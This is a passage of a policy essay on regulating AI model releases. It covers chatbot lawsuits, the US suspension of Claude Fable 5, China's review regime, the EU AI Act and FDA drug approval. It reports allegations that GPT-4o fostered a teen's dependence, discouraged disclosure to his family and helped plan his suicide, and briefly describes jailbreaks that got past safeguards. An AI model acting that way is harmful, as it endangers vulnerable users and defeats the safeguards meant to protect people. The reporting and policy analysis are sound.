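Liability is meant to make companies fix problems they have not fixed on their own. Most of the lawsuits against AI companies over deaths and delusions are unresolved, so the claims below about the chatbots' role in them are allegations.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam, who had killed himself that April at 16. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) summarises their complaint, which alleges that GPT-4o made Adam dependent on it, discouraged him from letting his family see that he was in danger, and helped him plan his death. OpenAI's software allegedly flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, with the number rising from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. If that is true, OpenAI's systems had detected the danger months before Adam died,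 but the conversations continued.

OpenAI replied in November 2025 that Adam had broken its terms of service by using ChatGPT without a parent's consent. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services more than 100 times, and that he had got past its safeguards by claiming to be inventing a character. This account of the defence comes from Orlins in *Objection*, a newsletter that sides with the family.

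Adam died about two weeks before the flattering update, so the quick rollback could not have helped him. It also returned users to an earlier version of GPT-4o, the model his parents blame. OpenAI did not remove GPT-4o from its consumer app until 13 February 2026, more than nine months after the rollback.

Seven more families sued OpenAI in November 2025, four over suicides and three over delusions that led to psychiatric treatment. Two other suits concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Both estates allege that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions, including the belief that she was spying on him. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit over Soelberg's death on the ground that a state court was hearing the one over his mother's, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s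 suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame. The state court has grouped the mother's case with a dozen others.

New suits followed in October 2026. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o wrote a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her medicine. She died the day before OpenAI removed the model from the app. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reported that OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used a model it has since discontinued.

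Withdrawing GPT-4o does not seem to have ended the problem, if a complaint about a later death is correct. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, killed himself in April 2026. His parents say he had asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days earlier and that nobody warned them (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026). Two further suits allege that months of conversations with ChatGPT caused psychosis (IT-Online, *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*, 2026).

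By early December 2026, more than 15 months after the Raines sued, no court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths. The question is difficult because some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would be suicidal whatever it told them. A court has to work out whether particular conversations led to a death.

Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, faced similar suits earlier. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle her case and several others on undisclosed terms. A settlement can compensate a family without years of litigation, but it does not establish whether the product was defective, so other developers learn little about what they have to change.

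The lawsuits may still have improved the product. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Regulators and politicians were also pressing the company, so the lawsuits were probably only part of the reason.

Courts can act faster when asked to stop a practice than when asked to decide who caused a death. The Dutch order against Grok, for example, came about 12 weeks after the surge.

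### When a patch is enough

| | The GPT-4o update | Grok's image editing | Deaths in the chatbot lawsuits (alleged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | Users, outside experts and OpenAI's staff | Victims, researchers and governments | Families, although OpenAI's software had allegedly flagged Adam Raine's messages |
| Time to a patch | About 5 days | 16 days on X, and longer in the separate app | 21 months from GPT-4o's launch to its removal from the consumer app |
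| Could anyone undo the harm? | Often, unless a user had acted on bad advice | Only partly, because copies remain | No |
| Would staged release have caught it? | A small trial did not | Almost certainly | Probably not |

Staged release would have worked well for Grok because the fault appeared as soon as people used the feature. It failed to catch the flattery in the GPT-4o update because OpenAI measured whether trial users liked the model, and people like being flattered.

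A preview is also likely to miss rare harms. Suppose a fault seriously harms one user in a million each day. In a 30-day preview with 10,000 users, it would harm 0.3 people on average, with about a 74% chance of harming no one. With 100 million users, it would harm about 100 people a day. A company looking for rare harms has to monitor for warning signs, such as the messages that OpenAI's software allegedly flagged.

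Supporters of early release can fairly cite the GPT-4o update as a case where correction after release worked. OpenAI had no test for flattery, so another month of the same tests would probably have missed the problem. The company recognised the fault within two days of release and had removed it for everyone two days later. It then added a test for flattery. It also learned how often people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year before.

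Many other faults are probably even easier to fix. If a chatbot refuses harmless questions or gets dates wrong, some users are annoyed for a day and the company corrects it. Newspapers seldom report such corrections, so the famous cases make patching look less effective than it usually is. Even so, OpenAI might have discovered the flattery by testing with a few thousand volunteers, as its new procedure allows, without exposing hundreds of millions of people to it.

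Correcting a product after release is enough if all of these conditions hold:

- Users can see the fault and report it, or the company's monitoring reliably detects it.
- The company hosts the product.
- Few people meet the fault before the company has had time to study the first results.
- The company can reverse a typical harmful outcome or pay for it.
- The company wants to remove the fault, or someone can quickly make it do so.

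The company has the most control over the third condition. If it had capped the growing chatbot in the first example at 2 million users for the first five days, there would have been 90 harmful outcomes instead of 310. Ninety might be acceptable if each one were a wasted afternoon, but not if each were a sexualised picture of a child. In that case, the company would have to find the fault before anyone outside could use the product.

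## Whether governments can judge a model fairly and in time

Government review before release helps only if officials can recognise a dangerous model, decide before the delay does too much harm, and treat every company alike. The United States first attempted it in 2026. China has reviewed public chatbots since 2023, and the European Union gained powers in August 2026 to enforce its rules on frontier models.

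Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, thinks security review before release is reasonable in principle. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), she proposes judging a review by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions:

1. **Which models does the review cover?** A developer should be able to predict the answer before it finishes training a model.
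2. **How long can it last?** There should be a maximum period, after which the company may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power.
3. **Who gets early access?** Officials should publish the criteria.
4. **How can a developer challenge a decision?** It should receive written reasons and be able to appeal to a different authority.
5. **What does the public learn?** At a minimum, officials should publish yearly figures on the models they reviewed, how long they took and what they decided.

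De Mooy would let officials keep their test methods secret. For decades, the American government published the encryption key lengths that triggered export controls but kept its assessment methods classified.

Her questions are about procedure. A government could answer all five well and still test for the wrong danger, so the accuracy of its judgments needs separate evidence.

### Executive Order 14409

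President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Some officials had wanted the government to see new models first without being able to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The order itself, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process along these lines:

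- The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects secret government networks, helps develop classified tests of hacking ability. Its director decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
- The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

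The 30-day review comes before the limited preview, though people often describe it as coming just before release. If a company gives a model to officials on 1 September and to its partners on 1 October, the public might get it a week later or in the spring, because the order doesn't limit how long the preview lasts. The order also sets no deadline for a decision and doesn't specify what happens if officials are still worried on day 30.

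Under section 3(c), "this section" can't be read as authority for mandatory licensing. This does not rule out all restrictions on releases, because section 5(a) preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. Under section 5(c), nobody can enforce the order against the government in court, so a company can't use it to insist on a decision after 30 days.

Because hacking ability triggers the review, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking might escape it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that major developers might also decline to take part, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It also warns that hackers may target the government's store of sensitive details about models.

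### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after signing the order, the administration used one of those other powers.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm in Washington | Anthropic receives an export-control directive and suspends both models worldwide |
| 26 June | The government lets a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
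| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on Fable 5 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 becomes available again |

The directive barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended everyone, and the public lost access for 19 days.

The government has said little about its reasons. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter cited national security but gave no specific details, and that officials described the evidence only verbally.

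Anthropic gave a much fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, many less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5. If this is right, suspending Fable 5 did almost nothing to keep these capabilities from attackers.

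Anthropic was defending its own product, and officials may have had secret evidence that the company never saw. But anyone with the Amazon report could easily check part of Anthropic's account by repeating the comparison with the other models. The government has not offered the public anything similar to check.

According to Anthropic, the government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before release. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, later examined both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the Commerce Department suspended a product whose original safeguards its own experts considered very good.

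The suspension led Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Whether this was an improvement depends on how dangerous the technique was, which is disputed.

Officials had no agreed standard for deciding when a jailbreak is serious enough to justify withdrawing a product. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The standard would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. The standard would make decisions more consistent, but the companies drafting it sell many of the products it would cover.

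Anthropic does not object to the government having the power to block releases, and its own draft bill would create that power. It complained that officials had not acted transparently, fairly or on the basis of technical facts.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

American export rules mainly cover sending goods, software or technology abroad. They also cover revealing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. Sending Fable 5's weights from Anthropic to a company in France would clearly be an export. But a customer in Paris who uses the hosted model receives only its answers, and the weights stay on the server.

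The Commerce Department's guidance supports the narrower reading. In opinions on cloud computing since 2009, the department has generally treated running software for a foreign customer as a service, not as an export of that software. In January 2025, the Biden administration introduced controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped that rule four months later.

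The government could argue that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology, such as instructions for building a restricted device. That argument would more easily justify restricting those answers than banning all foreigners from using the model for ordinary tasks such as spreadsheets. Officials can also control some services that Americans provide to foreign military and intelligence bodies, but most of Fable 5's customers were not such bodies. The Commerce Department does not appear to have explained publicly which theory it relied on.

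No court settled the question before the government lifted the controls. A company can appeal an export decision to the Commerce Department, the same department that made it. Congress has exempted export controls from most of the usual rules for challenging an agency in court, but a company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, wants lawyers to prepare such a case under the First Amendment. In a post quoted in Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, he asks who outside the AI companies would have the right to sue.

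The directive also created a problem for customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A hospital or bank that builds its software on one model now has to plan for losing that model suddenly.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6. It had planned open access, but on 26 June it gave the model only to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the government had asked for the limited release. The general release followed 13 days later, on 9 July.

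OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary and said it had shared the partners' identities with the government. But *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reported that Sam Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI supplied names and the government gave feedback. It isn't clear whether OpenAI could have admitted a customer that officials disliked.

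OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. OpenAI had rated the model below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model found flaws and some parts of an attack, but did not put together a complete one.

A delay of 13 days is short. In the earlier example of a hosted assistant worth $20 million a month, it would cost about $9 million. OpenAI also used the time to continue its human testing and to find out how often the safeguards blocked legitimate work. The preview may have been worthwhile, but outsiders cannot tell whether the government's part contributed anything, because officials have not said what they looked for or found.

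The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the process was voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic and a request from the same administration carried an implied threat. The liberal think tank also worries about favouritism. For example, officials could secretly approve one political party as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other.

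Thierer, who opposes licensing, made a similar complaint to Semafor (2026), saying that the administration seemed to be creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". People who want more regulation and those who want less therefore agree that the procedure was poor. It would be easier to tell whether the procedure was voluntary if a company had openly refused a request and kept its product on sale.

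### The unpublished framework

The agencies' 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later, the White House said the voluntary framework was complete, but wouldn't reveal what it contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials showed it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

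Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It excludes open models, which are the hardest to control after release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) adds that the framework was never likely to reach Chinese developers, who have little reason to want the American government's goodwill.

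Axios later reported in *Scoop* (2026) that people at the meeting could not scan or photograph the document, so companies had to rely on memory. The final version had no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release. Semafor reported a concern that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer, because they knew too little about what they would be agreeing to.

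A published hacking test could help a company train its model to do well on that test, or show attackers what to try. This justifies keeping the test questions secret, but not leaving a small developer unable to know whether the review covers its model or how long it may take. Representative Trahan and the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation were among those who criticised the decision, according to Fortune (2026).

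The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters because the UK AI Security Institute has often tested American models and, unlike its American counterpart, still reports some of its results.

The public does not know whether the government reviewed November's flagship models. In August, the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) does not mention a government review of GPT-6.2 Astra, and The Vanguard USA attributes the limits on GPT-6 Cyber to OpenAI. A review may still have taken place, since the order provides for confidentiality. Anthropic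 also promised officials in June early access to any model that materially advanced abilities relevant to national security, which could well include Mythos 5.2.

### The American testing centre

CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the president prefers the term "super intelligence". Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In April, the government hired a director and fired him within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has run the centre since.

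If CAISSI spent its whole yearly budget testing the 44 major models that four companies released by mid-November, it would have about $227,000 for each. OpenAI used more than 700,000 processor hours just to search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed price of $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million, or a tenth of CAISSI's budget. The centre can avoid some of this expense by using the companies' computers and testing only the most dangerous models. The NSA has far more money and hacking expertise, but its budget and methods are secret.

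CAISSI has also stopped publishing its assessments of models. De Mooy says the administration reportedly told it to stop days after the June order. In November, the Associated Press cited two former officials who said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Reporting to the White House may bring CAISSI more influence and money, but it also makes an awkward finding easier for politicians to soften.

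The White House has set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is also a member. Toh, of the Brennan Center, fears that these appointments will leave model safety to secret national security decisions, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The force's role in individual releases is unclear.

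On 16 October, CAISSI, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) reports that the document covers cases in which an AI agent takes significant actions nobody told it to take. One practice is to begin a training run only after a structured risk assessment, which addresses dangers that a review at release would miss.

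On 2 December, the NSA and two other bodies disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the encryption now in use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat and did not name the systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). These publications suggest that the agencies can explain a risk in general terms without revealing secrets, but do not help anyone judge how the government treats a particular model.

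### China's security assessment and filing

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. A company needs a security assessment and a filing to offer the public in mainland China a service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes almost any general chatbot. The filing works like a licence, because these services cannot lawfully launch without it. The rules exempt research and internal use.

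The company first tests its own model and sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Officials there review the documents and question the model themselves, and the national office makes the final decision. An app that only uses somebody else's approved model can go through a simpler local registration.

The regulator's technical committee published detailed instructions for the tests in February 2024, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025. The 2024 version lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and inaccuracy in sensitive uses such as medicine. The company has to write at least 2,000 test questions. The main pass marks are:

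| Test | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | At least 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 300 | No more than 5% refused |

A developer can therefore find out in advance what its model will have to do. The last row is particularly sensible, because a reviewer who penalizes only harmful answers encourages companies to block anything doubtful, as Anthropic's new filter blocked some ordinary coding.

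But the tests focus on what a chatbot says, especially about politics. The 2024 document tells companies to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves, or help with malicious software and biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for any of these. A model as good at hacking as Mythos could pass if it answered political questions correctly.

The CAC reported that 302 services had completed the process by the end of 2024, including 238 that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. The 238 completed in 2024 average between four and five a week, so a large country can review many products. Many were modest services for one industry, and the companies did most of the testing.

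The measures set no deadline for the assessment, and the time it takes varies. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August. In July 2024, the Financial Times quoted an employee of a Hangzhou AI company who said its model had failed at first for reasons that weren't clear. The company asked others in the industry what to change and passed on the second attempt, but the process took months.

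Chinese law generally lets a company ask the government to reconsider a decision, but judging by that employee's story, companies in practice have to guess what was wrong and apply again. The CAC publishes the names of approved services, and apps must display the approved model's name and filing number. The agency does not publish refusals or test results, so outsiders can't calculate how many products fail or tell whether the approved ones are safer.

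### The European Union's model report

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, and has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. De Mooy warns that computing power is only a rough screen. More efficient training can produce the same abilities with fewer operations, and a little extra training can add a dangerous ability to a model below the threshold.

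The EU's *Code of Practice* for these models, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. The company sends the Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it releases the model in Europe. The report has to explain:

- what the model can do and how the company expects people to use it
- how the company tested for four risks, namely help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation
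- which safeguards it chose, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable
- what outside evaluators found, if the company had to use them

A company acting in good faith can send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 working days later. It does not have to wait for the Commission's answer, so the Commission may receive its main evidence on launch day, just as the public did with Astra's system card. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that have not signed must still obey the AI Act and show in another way that they do.

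Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, run its own tests on a model, and order a company to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company has a right to be heard first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. For models that were on the European market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

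By early December 2026, four months after gaining these powers, the Commission did not appear to have publicly fined a frontier developer or ordered a recall under them. Companies may be complying, or the AI Office may still be learning how to use its powers. Officials may also hear about problems late. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that the act defines a "serious incident" for AI systems but not for the models inside them, which makes it unclear when a frontier developer has to report one.

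Critics of European regulation point to products that came late to Europe.

| Product | First release elsewhere | Release in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 |
| Meta AI, an assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 |

All four delays came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, so reviews under the act did not cause them. Ireland's data protection regulator had raised questions about Bard and Meta AI, and Apple blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. Regulation in general does seem to delay products in Europe, but these cases are little evidence of how much a model report delays a release.

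The delay to Bard's European launch led to some changes. The Irish regulator said Google had made the product more transparent and changed users' controls before the launch, and had agreed to report back after three months. These changes concerned privacy, so they don't show that a regulator can find dangerous abilities in a model.

A closer comparison with the suspension of Fable 5 is Italy's action against ChatGPT in 2023. At the end of March, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. Within two weeks, the authority published a list of what OpenAI had to change, and the service returned on 28 April. The block lasted about four weeks, longer than the suspension of Fable 5, but the reasons for it and the conditions for ending it were public.

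### The three systems compared

| De Mooy's question | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Closed models with advanced hacking abilities, above a secret threshold | Most chatbots open to the public | Models presumed risky above 10^25 operations |
| How long? | Up to 30 days before partners get the model, then no clear rule | No deadline, and sometimes months | No waiting period |
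| Who gets early access? | Partners chosen with the government, by unpublished criteria | No comparable process | The company decides |
| How to challenge a decision? | No rights under the order, and limited court review of export controls | In practice, change the model and apply again | A hearing, then the EU's court |
| What does the public learn? | General guidance, but no results for particular models | Approved services, but not refusals | Summaries from companies where needed, while full reports stay confidential |

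The European Union does best on De Mooy's questions, largely because its rules are in a published law. But a company can release a model before the Commission has read its report, so the system depends on officials acting quickly after release, which they cannot do for open weights.

China has shown that officials can review hundreds of products against published standards. This is weaker evidence that officials can judge a frontier model, because checking a chatbot's answers is much easier than finding out whether an agent can hack into a bank.

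The American government tests for the ability that worries experts most, and it acted within three days of Fable 5's release. It does worst on procedure. Roughly 100 organisations had approved early access by August, according to De Mooy, but there were no published criteria for getting it.

A government could combine the better parts of these approaches by publishing a computing threshold as Europe does, keeping the hacking tests secret as the NSA does, and grading companies on wrongful refusals as China does. Expertise would be the hardest part to copy because it takes years to build, and CAISI has been losing it as staff leave.

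### A public record of reviews

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, has shown how an agency can publish test results without helping criminals. In the spring of 2026, its investigators tried to get attack plans from Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They got past the safeguards on each in less than 12 hours of testing, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The GAO's report leaves out the prompts and does not link the detailed findings to particular products. It includes the companies' replies, and the GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to compare the products.

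A reviewing agency could publish an entry for each model in the same way. It would list the dates officials received the model and reached a decision, the kind of risk they tested for, the outcome, and the legal basis for any restriction. The entry for Fable 5 would also have to record whether officials had checked weaker models for the ability to do the same thing.

Such a record would show whether the review was prompt and consistent, but a list of blocked models can't show whether officials blocked the right ones. Suppose they review 44 models in a year, of which 4 are dangerous, and correctly judge 90% of the dangerous models and 90% of the safe ones. On average, they will block 3.6 dangerous models and 4 safe ones, so more than half of the blocks will be mistakes.

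The agency could estimate these error rates by testing its own reviewers. Independent researchers would give them some models with a hidden dangerous ability or a known jailbreak, and others with neither, without saying which were which. The American government tests airport screeners similarly, by sending undercover agents through with fake weapons. In 2015, ABC News reported that screeners had missed the weapons in 67 of 70 tests.

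If reviewers found 18 of 20 planted faults within 30 days and raised few false alarms, the case for letting them delay a release would be much stronger. If they found only 5, a company could reasonably object to waiting for them, and the public would have little reason to feel safer when they approved a model.

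## What the approval of drugs and aircraft shows

Nobody has measured how well officials judge AI models, but other regulators have been approving or rejecting dangerous products for decades. The United States has certified aircraft designs since the 1920s and reviewed new drugs before sale since 1938. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, wants AI companies to be required to convince a federal regulator, as drug makers are. In October 2026 he called this "the very least we should have for AI", according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*.

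### How a new drug reaches patients

A company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug. It tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals, then sends the FDA the results and a plan for human trials. The agency then has 30 days to stop the trials from starting. The figures in the table come from the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research.

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
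|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Look for signs that the drug works, and for more side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Show a benefit and find less common side effects | 25% to 30% |

By these figures, only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter human trials pass all three phases. About 63 others pass at least one phase and then fail, so good early results don't reliably show that a drug works.

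The company then applies for approval, traditionally with evidence from two large controlled trials, although the FDA can accept one trial with other supporting evidence. The agency aims to decide on most new drugs within about a year. According to *Clinical Trials 101*, an Emory University blog post, a drug takes 12 years on average from conception to approval. Research and testing therefore take far longer than the FDA's final review.

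The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, which appears on the label. Doctors may prescribe it for other uses, but the company generally can't promote those uses without new evidence.

Some side effects are too rare to show up in a trial. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of including even one case. The FDA therefore collects reports of harm after approval and can require further studies. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) notes that the agency has much less power after approval, because the company already has permission to sell.

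### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

In 1937, more than 100 Americans died after taking a medicine that its maker had dissolved in a poisonous liquid. Congress responded by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the FDA did not object in time, the company could sell the drug, so a slow review favoured the company.

Thalidomide was a sedative that European companies sold from 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. More than 10,000 children were born with deformities. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, kept it off the American market because she thought its testing was inadequate.

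The drug still reached American patients, because the law allowed companies to distribute unapproved drugs for research with almost no supervision. Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that 1,200 doctors received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets. About 20,000 patients took them, including 624 reported to be pregnant, and ten deformed babies were born to women who had taken tablets from American sources early in pregnancy. The doctors did not have to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

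In 1962, Congress required companies to get the FDA's permission for human trials and, with some exceptions, the participants' consent. It also removed the deadline for the FDA's decision and required companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe.

The rules on trials addressed what had gone wrong in the United States. The requirement to prove that drugs work came from Senator Estes Kefauver's earlier campaign against high drug prices and exaggerated claims. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubts that this requirement would have become law without thalidomide. An AI disaster could similarly win votes for measures that would not have prevented it.

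### The two errors of an approval system

A regulator can approve a harmful product, or it can delay or reject a good one. More testing usually reduces the first error but makes the second worse.

Suppose companies submit 100 drugs, of which 90 are good and 10 are harmful. Each harmful drug kills 1,000 people before the regulator withdraws it. A three-month review catches 6 of the harmful drugs, and a fifteen-month review catches 9. Each good drug saves 20 lives a year, so delaying all 90 by a year results in 1,800 more deaths.

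| | No review | Three months | Fifteen months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful drugs approved | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Deaths from harmful drugs | 10,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Deaths while good drugs wait | 0 | 450 | 2,250 |
| Total deaths | 10,000 | 4,450 | 3,250 |
| Total if each good drug saves 50 lives a year | 10,000 | 5,125 | 6,625 |

Either review is much better than none, but the longer review is better than the shorter one only if a good drug saves fewer than about 33 lives a year.

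Officials have reason to worry more about approving a bad drug than about delaying a good one, because reporters can find people harmed by a bad drug much more easily than people who died waiting for a good one. Companies also spend more as the evidence requirements grow. Seidman cites the drug maker Parke-Davis, which submitted 27 pages for a new product in 1938, 12,370 pages for a contraceptive in 1962, and about 72,000 pages for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968.

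### Peltzman's estimate and its critics

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the effect of the 1962 law on the number of new drugs. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas a year between 1951 and 1962, but only 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970. He built a model from earlier data on the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the number of existing drugs. It predicted that companies would have introduced about 41 new drugs a year after 1962 without the law, so he attributed the whole decline to the law.

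Peltzman also estimated how much money people had wasted on ineffective drugs. He reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors, demand for a new drug would have dropped as doctors learned that it didn't work. He compared demand soon after launch with demand four years later and found little difference. According to Seidman's summary, Peltzman put the law's benefit from reducing this waste at about $100 million a year, and its costs at $350 million to $450 million. Peltzman concluded that the law's net effect on consumers was like a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases.

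His argument about waste depends on doctors noticing when a drug doesn't work. Seidman points out that without large controlled experiments, doctors will generally learn little from experience, since many patients recover anyway. Demand for a useless drug could therefore stay high for years. The FDA reviewed drugs that had entered the market between 1938 and 1962. By 1984 it had finished reviewing 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them ineffective.

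The model that predicted 41 drugs a year relied on only 15 years of data. It couldn't account for a shortage of new scientific ideas, or for thalidomide making companies more cautious regardless of the law. Drug research also became less productive in Britain, which did not pass the same law, though the decline there was smaller. Counting drugs gives a slight variation on an old medicine the same weight as a major advance. Peltzman partly addressed this by checking his results against expert ratings of the drugs.

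The 1962 law probably reduced the number of new drugs, but Peltzman seems to have underestimated what people gained from it. Any estimate for AI would be similarly hard to make, because nobody can count the products that companies decided not to develop.

### Approval before proof

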